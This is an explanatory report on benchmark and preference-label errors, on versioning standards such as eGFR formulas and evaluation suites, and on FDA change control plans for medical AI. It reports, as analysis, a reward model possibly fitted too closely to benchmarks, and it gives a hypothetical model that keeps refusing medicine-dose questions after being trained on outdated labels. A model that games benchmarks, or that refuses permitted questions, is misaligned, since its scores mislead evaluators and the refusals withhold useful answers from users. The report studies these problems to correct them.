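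874 items had a positive score. GPT-5.4 judged each label after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Excluding items with no clear answer, it judged 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items to be mislabeled. A much simpler method, counting how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, reached 91.5%, so an auditor without time to fit the full model could use that instead. The full method also needs many models. Its precision on the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models and 97% with half of them, but 71% with seven, slightly worse than counting disagreements.

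These figures measure agreement with another strong model, which may make the same mistakes as the models in the panel. Excluding GPT-5.4's own answers from the analysis left the ranking almost unchanged, but that doesn't rule out errors that many models share. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items by hand, they found that GPT-5.4 had correctly identified many errors but had sometimes defended a label where both answers were acceptable. GPQA provides another check because two independent experts had to answer each of its questions correctly. Six of the 165 GPQA items were flagged, and only one was among the top 200. On those six, weaker models seem to have guessed while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong answer, a pattern that a wrong answer key would also produce.

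The method also misses many errors. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. At those rates, there are about 710 doubtful items among the 874 flagged and about 550 among the other 18,290, so the flagged list contains a little over half of the doubtful items. As with ImageNet, an auditor needs a random sample of the unflagged items to estimate the total.

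### Where the wrong labels came from

Land and Bikel found three main causes. The most common was a mechanical rule for creating labels. RM-Bench, for example, takes a good answer and adds factual errors to make the rejected one. In its hardest chat questions, the correct answer is short and the faulty one is long and detailed. The audit flagged 32% of these items, a far higher share than in any other part of the seven benchmarks. The audit's instructions may explain some of this. Models had to value detail without letting length influence them, which is hard when one answer is a single sentence.

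The second cause was copying. Errors in GSM8K and in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, reappeared in newer benchmarks whose creators had assumed the old answer keys were correct. Mistaken preference labels spread the same way. Some benchmarks generate several variants of each source item, so one mistake can count several times in a score. Someone who corrects the original then has to find and correct every variant, and in preference benchmarks the old answer may appear inside a longer text instead of in an answer field.

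The remaining items had no single best answer. In one RM-Bench item, somebody asks how to beat their wife at checkers. Both answers refuse to help, apparently taking the question as one about domestic violence, yet the benchmark marks one refusal as better. The item is one of nine variants that each pair two such refusals. Changing the label would not help, so the sensible correction is to remove the items or write a proper answer.

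### A reward model that matched the wrong labels

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, matched the flagged labels 78% of the time on preference tests, compared with 38% for other reward models. On the multiple-choice tests, reward models didn't match wrong answer keys unusually often.

Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. The benchmark items may have been in the model's training data by accident, since its developers trained it on 40 million pairs drawn from public preference datasets, some of which may overlap with the sources of the benchmarks. Or the developers may have fitted the model too closely to the benchmarks without training on the items, for example by choosing training data or model versions that raised its scores. Nobody can tell from the model's answers alone which explanation is right. Skywork released the training data for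 an earlier generation of its reward models but not for V2, so outsiders can't search V2's data for the flagged items. A model could also match wrong labels because it learned the same rule of thumb as the people who wrote them.

About 6% of the preference items were flagged. If the 40-point difference applied to all of them, it would change its score by a little over 2 points across the four benchmarks and by about 13 points on RM-Bench's hardest chat questions.

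The finding also matters for *Helpful or Safe?*, which appears to have used the same model as one of its general-purpose judges. The paper describes the model as trained without UltraFeedback, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without the V2 training data. If that data included some of UltraFeedback's pairs or close copies of them, the 73.0% agreement would be less independent than it looks.

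### When the guideline changes

A preference label that was correct when it was made can become outdated when the guideline changes. Suppose a company tells annotators to prefer a refusal whenever someone asks about the dose of a medicine. After users complain, the company changes the guideline to prefer an accurate answer with a warning. A model trained on the old labels will keep refusing.

Adding new labels may not be enough. If the dataset has 4,000 old pairs on medicine doses that favour refusing and the company adds 1,000 new ones that favour answering, 80% of the labels still favour refusing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, refusing keeps a reward advantage of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The company has to relabel or remove the old pairs. It also has to update its test set, because answers that follow the new guideline would be marked wrong under the old key.

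Argilla switched from the overall score to the average rating to choose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. This changed the chosen answer for half of the prompts, even though the answers and the judge stayed the same. Argilla did not have to rate the answers again because the dataset included the separate ratings, not only the final labels.

The same problem arises when a new judge replaces the old one. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) compared training on UltraFeedback's existing answers with training on answers from the model itself. GPT-4 had labelled the UltraFeedback answers, and PairRM, a model that compares two answers, labelled the model's own. To avoid confusing a difference in answers with a difference in judges, the researchers had PairRM relabel the UltraFeedback pairs too. This also replaced any label that was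 wrong because of a faulty 10, but it couldn't change which two answers were in each pair.

Before relabelling everything, a company can estimate how many labels the new guideline affects. Annotators relabel one random sample under the new guideline and another under the old one. If 12% of the labels change in the first sample and 9% in the second, only about 3 percentage points come from the new guideline, and the rest come from annotators' inconsistency. Breaking the results down by topic may show that the changes caused by the guideline are nearly all in medicine and law, in which case the company can relabel only those topics.

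### Error and legitimate disagreement

In their audit, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 separate definitions of wrong labels and subjective items. A label is wrong if the rejected answer is objectively better. An item is subjective if both answers are acceptable and people differ over style, length, formality or cultural norms. Changing the label on a subjective item would only replace one person's taste with another's.

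One label per pair isn't enough to distinguish labelling mistakes from real differences in preference. Suppose 60% of the labels on a certain kind of pair favour the shorter answer. Perhaps everybody prefers the shorter answer and 40% of the labels are careless mistakes, or perhaps every label is accurate and 40% of people prefer the longer one. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in both cases. Strong optimisation against that reward produces short answers for everyone, which is right in the first case but disappoints 40% of users in the second.

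Asking the same people to label the same comparisons again would help to show whether they disagree because of random mistakes or stable tastes. If 40% of the labels are random mistakes, a person will agree with their own earlier label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the labels reflect stable tastes, people will agree with themselves nearly always and with one another much less. Clearer instructions and more labels can fix careless mistakes. If tastes differ, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the split, and the developer has to either decide whose preference the model should follow or let users choose.

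Land and Bikel consider subjective pairs usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but poorly suited to a benchmark, which treats each label as correct. That is reasonable if the differences between annotators cancel out, but if most annotators share a taste that many users don't, averaging preserves the majority's view. UltraFeedback can't show where people disagree, because GPT-4 supplied all the ratings. Finding that out would require ratings from people, since repeat ratings from GPT-4 would only measure its consistency.

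## Preparing models and evaluations for the next revision

Many of the repairs described so far were slow because nobody had saved information that would have taken almost no effort to keep. Keeping better records is the easiest way to prepare. Building a small set of trusted labels takes more work, and measuring the same cases under the old and new standards takes even more.

### Raw values and version numbers

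A hospital should store a derived value such as eGFR together with the measurement behind it. Suppose it has kept only an old eGFR of 20.8 for the 60-year-old man in the kidney example. If the laboratory used the race coefficient, his creatinine was 3.5 and the 2021 formula gives 19.2. If it didn't, his creatinine was 3.1 and the 2021 formula gives 22.2. Transplant waiting time starts when eGFR falls to 20, so without the creatinine value the hospital can't tell whether he would have qualified. A result recorded only as "above 60" is worse, because no formula can turn it back into a number.

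The raw material of a preference dataset is the answers and every separate rating of them. UltraFeedback included both, so Argilla could change the rule for choosing the better answer without paying for new ratings. The raw material of a benchmark is each model's full response to each item. *UTBoost* could regrade a whole leaderboard because the agents' old patches still existed.

Raw values are much less useful without a record of how they were measured. Creatinine tests in different Dutch laboratories gave different readings for the same sample, so a creatinine value should be stored with the name of the test method. Formulas, label sets, annotation guidelines and grading models also each need a recorded version and the date when people started using it. The safest version number for a file is a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits a single character.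 For a grading model that runs on a company's servers, the safest identifier is the exact dated release, since the company can change the model behind a general name. A bill of materials can include these entries.

With version records, researchers would not have needed to write an algorithm to guess when a laboratory had changed its creatinine test. Version records would also have made it possible to tell apart the several datasets called "UltraFeedback binarized".

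### A small set of trusted labels

The next step is to keep a few hundred items with carefully checked labels that no one who trains a model or maintains the standard can access. Reusing the same items makes comparisons between versions of the standard more precise. Suppose one version of a label set agrees with 470 of 500 trusted labels. The next version corrects 10 labels but introduces 30 errors, so it agrees with 450. The drop is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. With two separate random samples of 500, the interval would be about ±3.4 points.

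A small random set can miss rare errors. UltraFeedback had about 2,000 wrong scores out of roughly 256,000, so a random sample of 100 scores would have had a 46% chance of including none of them. Argilla found the problem by reading the answers with the highest scores. A trusted set should therefore include extra items from the ends of the scale and from near each cut-off. It should also record how many items each of these groups has in the whole dataset, so that an analyst can still calculate an overall error rate. New people should recheck the set occasionally, because guidelines change and trusted labels can be wrong.

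### A bridging study

A bridging study measures the same cases under an old standard and its replacement. Suppose a hospital wants to replace its creatinine formula for eGFR with one based on cystatin C. It applies both formulas to a single blood sample from each of 400 patients, deliberately including many whose eGFR is close to 30, the point below which doctors halve the dose of one drug. Within each of two patient groups, the change in patients' eGFR from the old formula to the new has a standard deviation of 8 units.

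| | Patients | Average change in eGFR (95% interval) | Old eGFR between 20 and 40 | Half dose becomes full | Full dose becomes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | +2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) | 90 | 16 | 9 |
| Group B | 100 | −6.0 (−7.6 to −4.4) | 30 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 400 | 0.0 (−0.9 to 0.9) | 120 | 17 | 17 |

The average eGFR and the number of patients on half a dose stay the same. But 34 of the 120 patients near the cut-off would get a different dose, and 27% of those in group B would move to half a dose, compared with 10% of those in group A. A hospital that checked only the average in the bottom row would not know to warn anyone about these changes.

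The study measures how far the two standards differ but can't determine which one is right. Determining that also requires the reference measurement, here measured GFR, for at least some of the patients.

### Converting, refitting or retraining

A conversion formula is exact when the new value can be calculated from data already on file, as the 2021 eGFR can from creatinine, age and sex. It is also good enough when the individual changes vary too little to affect a decision. In the imaginary hospital, adding 2 units for group A and subtracting 6 for group B would give roughly the right average for a research study. But it wouldn't give the right dose for a patient near 30, whose converted value would typically still be about 8 units away from the new one.

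No formula can restore a distinction that the old standard never recorded. In the chest X-ray data, "emphysema" covers both a lung disease and air under the skin, so somebody has to look at the images to separate the two. Merging categories is easy. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) uses a lookup table to merge 10,412 fine-grained word meanings into 6,505 broader ones, but the table can't be used to split them again.

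A model that takes the standard as an input may need refitting. The hospital can start by running the model on both sets of values for the 400 patients to see how much the predicted risks change. Checking whether the new predictions are accurate takes longer because it requires waiting for outcomes. If 5% of the patients develop kidney failure within two years, there will be only 20 cases, which is enough for a rough check of the average predicted risk but too few to re-estimate the whole equation.

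Until enough outcomes are available, the hospital can calculate the old value in the background and give it to the old model. This keeps the predictions, and any unfairness in them, unchanged. A hospital that dropped race from its eGFR formula probably wouldn't want to keep using race this way.

When the standard supplied the training labels, changing the inputs does nothing, and the developer has to retrain the model on new labels. Relabelling has become cheaper. Philippov and colleagues had language models relabel SemCor, the main training collection for telling word meanings apart, for $866 with GPT-5.5 and $155 with Gemma, an open model. Three older systems, retrained on the new labels with no other change, gained several points on test sets whose labels had stayed the same.

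### Versions in evaluations

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains how a score change caused by revising a test can look like progress. Each test has a version, such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, developers raise the number after any change that could make scores incomparable, such as a new prompt, a corrected dataset or a different scoring rule. They change the letter when users have to call the test differently.

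In February 2026 one test, MLE-bench, went from 3-A to 4-B in a week, partly because its developers raised a time limit to six minutes. In a made-up example, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4. When someone reruns GPT-4o on version 4, it scores 92.0%, so about a quarter of the apparent gain came from the test. (With standard errors of 4 to 6 points, even the whole gain could be noise.)

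Evaluators can instead test the new model on the old version of the benchmark. This avoids rerunning every earlier model but keeps any errors that the new version fixed. Rerunning becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model. If only the answer key has changed, though, evaluators can rescore saved responses without rerunning any models.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used tool. Its *Task Configuration Reference* tells developers to raise a task's version number after any breaking change and to describe the change in the task's notes. Each task has only one version number, so users have to read the notes to find out whether old scores are still valid.

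### A benchmark with a complete history

The word sense benchmark by Philippov and colleagues has much more complete records. Its task is to choose a word's meaning in a sentence from those listed in WordNet, for example whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. The labels come from a 2017 collection, which another team corrected in 2022 and Philippov and colleagues then corrected again.

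The team began with 4,917 items and selected the 363 on which at least six of eight GPT-5.5 runs disagreed with the 2022 label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these items separately, without knowing which meaning was the old label or which ones the models preferred. If two of the three agreed on a meaning, it became the label. If at least two couldn't answer, or all three chose differently, the item was removed. The team had set this rule in advance. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, and anyone can look up the three reviewers' choices for each.

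The published file never changes, so a further correction would be a new version with its own hash. Editing a prompt likewise creates a new prompt with a new identifier. Each result comes with the model's exact version, the date, the prompt, the hash of the dataset and every raw response. Whenever someone changes the code, software recalculates the published scores from those responses. The records also document irregularities, such as the 297 items that Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

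Because the responses are on file, Philippov and colleagues could score the same ones under all three sets of labels:

| System | 2017 labels (%) | 2022 labels (%) | 2026 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are older-style systems built for this one task. SANDWiCH ranked first among the 11 systems under the 2017 labels and sixth under the 2026 labels.

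The table also shows why old and new scores don't belong in one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard listed ConSeC with its published score from the 2017 labels, 81.8%, and GPT-4o-mini with a new score of 82.7%. GPT-4o-mini would appear better, although ConSeC beats it under every set of labels. A leaderboard should rescore every model under one version or keep a separate ranking for each version.

The way the team chose items probably helped the language models. Reviewers saw an item only if GPT-5.5 had disputed its label, so every correction moved towards a meaning that some language model preferred. The reviewing software also highlighted meanings that earlier annotators or models had found plausible. This can't fully explain the language models' gains, since Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and still gained 3.3 points from the last correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5 and 0.7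 for ConSeC. But nobody has checked a random sample of the other 4,554 labels, so the benchmark's remaining error rate is unknown.

### Change control plans for medical AI

In the United States, makers of medical AI also usually need new FDA authorization to make a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance and make them without another application, as long as it follows the plan. The current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dated August 2025, recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the first final version, agency staff stressed that plans are optional and that a change outside the plan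 will probably need a new submission.

Switching to a better pulse oximeter seems to fit well within such a plan. In that first version, from December 2024, FDA listed new sources of the same type of input, such as different makes or models of a device, among the changes a plan may cover. A company whose model reads oxygen saturation could promise to test each new oximeter on patients wearing both the old and new devices, and to accept the new one only if the model's predicted risks stay accurate for every range of skin tone.

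It is less certain that a new kidney formula would qualify. The same list includes limited changes to how a device transforms its inputs, which could cover recalculating eGFR from creatinine, but it doesn't mention clinical formulas. The FDA also wants planned changes to be specific and testable, and a manufacturer can't specify a formula that doesn't exist yet. The manufacturer could instead describe a class of formulas and the bridging study each would have to pass, but it would be wise to ask the agency first.

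Changing the training label is harder still. If a company retrained a sepsis model on the 2025 version of the SOFA score, a different set of patients would count as having sepsis. The FDA generally expects changes made under a plan to stay within the device's intended use and the conditions it is meant for, and a new definition of the disease might fall outside them.

No plan is enough by itself, because a model's inputs can change without the manufacturer modifying anything. When a hospital laboratory switches formulas, the model starts receiving different numbers, and the manufacturer will find out only if it monitors those inputs or the hospital tells it.

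Few companies use these plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. One device with a plan is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes its update, which had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The developers also checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

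The rules for the plans are still developing. The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers marketing applications and life-cycle management, has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

### One standard or several

All this preparation assumes that everybody will keep sharing a standard. The main argument against sharing one is that it creates a "monoculture", a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can make worse hires when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm used before.

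Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is suitable, and chance decides which firm picks first. A shared algorithm ranks the suitable applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. Each firm's own interviewer, judging independently, ranks that applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, and the suitable applicant gets a job 80% of the time. If both use their interviewers, the suitable applicant gets a job 81.25% of the time, because the second interviewer can correct the first one's mistake.

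But neither firm has a reason to go back to its interviewer. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm finds the suitable applicant 40% of the time with the algorithm and 37.5% with the interviewer. If the rival uses an interviewer, the firm succeeds 47.5% of the time with the algorithm and about 41% with the interviewer.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied applicants rather than firms, comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if failures were independent. If three services each wrongly reject 10% of people, independence implies that all three reject 0.1%. If the true figure is 2%, shared errors have made rejection by all three 20 times as common. In their experiments, training on shared data reliably raised this ratio, while building on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

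Language models now make many of the same errors, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Newer evidence comes from the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the word sense benchmark, on which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were each right about two-thirds of the time. If their mistakes were independent, any two of them would give the same answer on at most about 55% of the items, but every pair did so on at least 79%. The lexicographers agreed with one another considerably less often than the models did. These items are unusually hard, so the models would presumably share fewer mistakes on ordinary text, but hard items are also where a second opinion would be most useful.

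On the other hand, having several standards would make results harder to compare, and each would need upkeep. Seven volunteers took about two years to check RVL-CDIP once. If the same people had to look after three datasets, each would get a third of the attention and errors would last longer. Several teams published better labels for ImageNet without coordinating, and most researchers kept using the old ones. A single standard can also be corrected once for everyone. When the American kidney societies recommended a new formula, laboratories didn't each have to investigate their own.

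More standards help only if their errors differ. Two label sets from the same annotators, or from language models that make the same mistakes, would double the cost and add little. It is usually better to report results on one main standard and check a sample with a different kind of measurement. For example, a laboratory could report creatinine-based eGFR for everyone and test cystatin C in 300 random patients a year. Assuming the spread from the bridging example, this would measure the average gap between the two to within about 0.9 units, which is precise enough to notice if it drifted. A full second standard is easier to justify where one mistake can shut the same person out everywhere, as in hiring.

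### Who should maintain a standard

Maintaining a standard brings very little credit compared with publishing one. Outsiders found the errors in several of the cases here, including UltraFeedback and SWE-bench Pro.

The publisher is best placed to maintain the standard, since it has the raw data and controls the download page. It should name a contact for error reports and set aside money for corrections. If it can't continue, it should hand the work over or mark the standard as unmaintained. It seems fair for companies that advertise their scores on a benchmark to help pay for it.

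A company that pays for corrections shouldn't control them, because maintainers can have a stake in the results. OpenAI's audits affected benchmarks that rank its models against competitors'. Philippov and several co-authors work for Glite, which created the map of broader word meanings used in their study. They disclosed this and repeated the analysis with three public maps. When a change is disputed, a fixed rule and outside reviewers guard against bias better than the maintainers' good intentions do.

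Maintainers should announce an error wherever people get the standard and notify known users directly. They should identify the affected versions, the size and direction of the error in each group, and the cut-offs it could affect, and say whether old results need recalculating. Microsoft gave users no such instructions when it withdrew MS-Celeb-1M.

Maintainers can rarely force anyone to switch to a revised standard. The American transplant network could, because it sets the rules for its hospitals. Maintainers of AI benchmarks have no such authority, but conferences and leaderboards could refuse any score reported without a version number.
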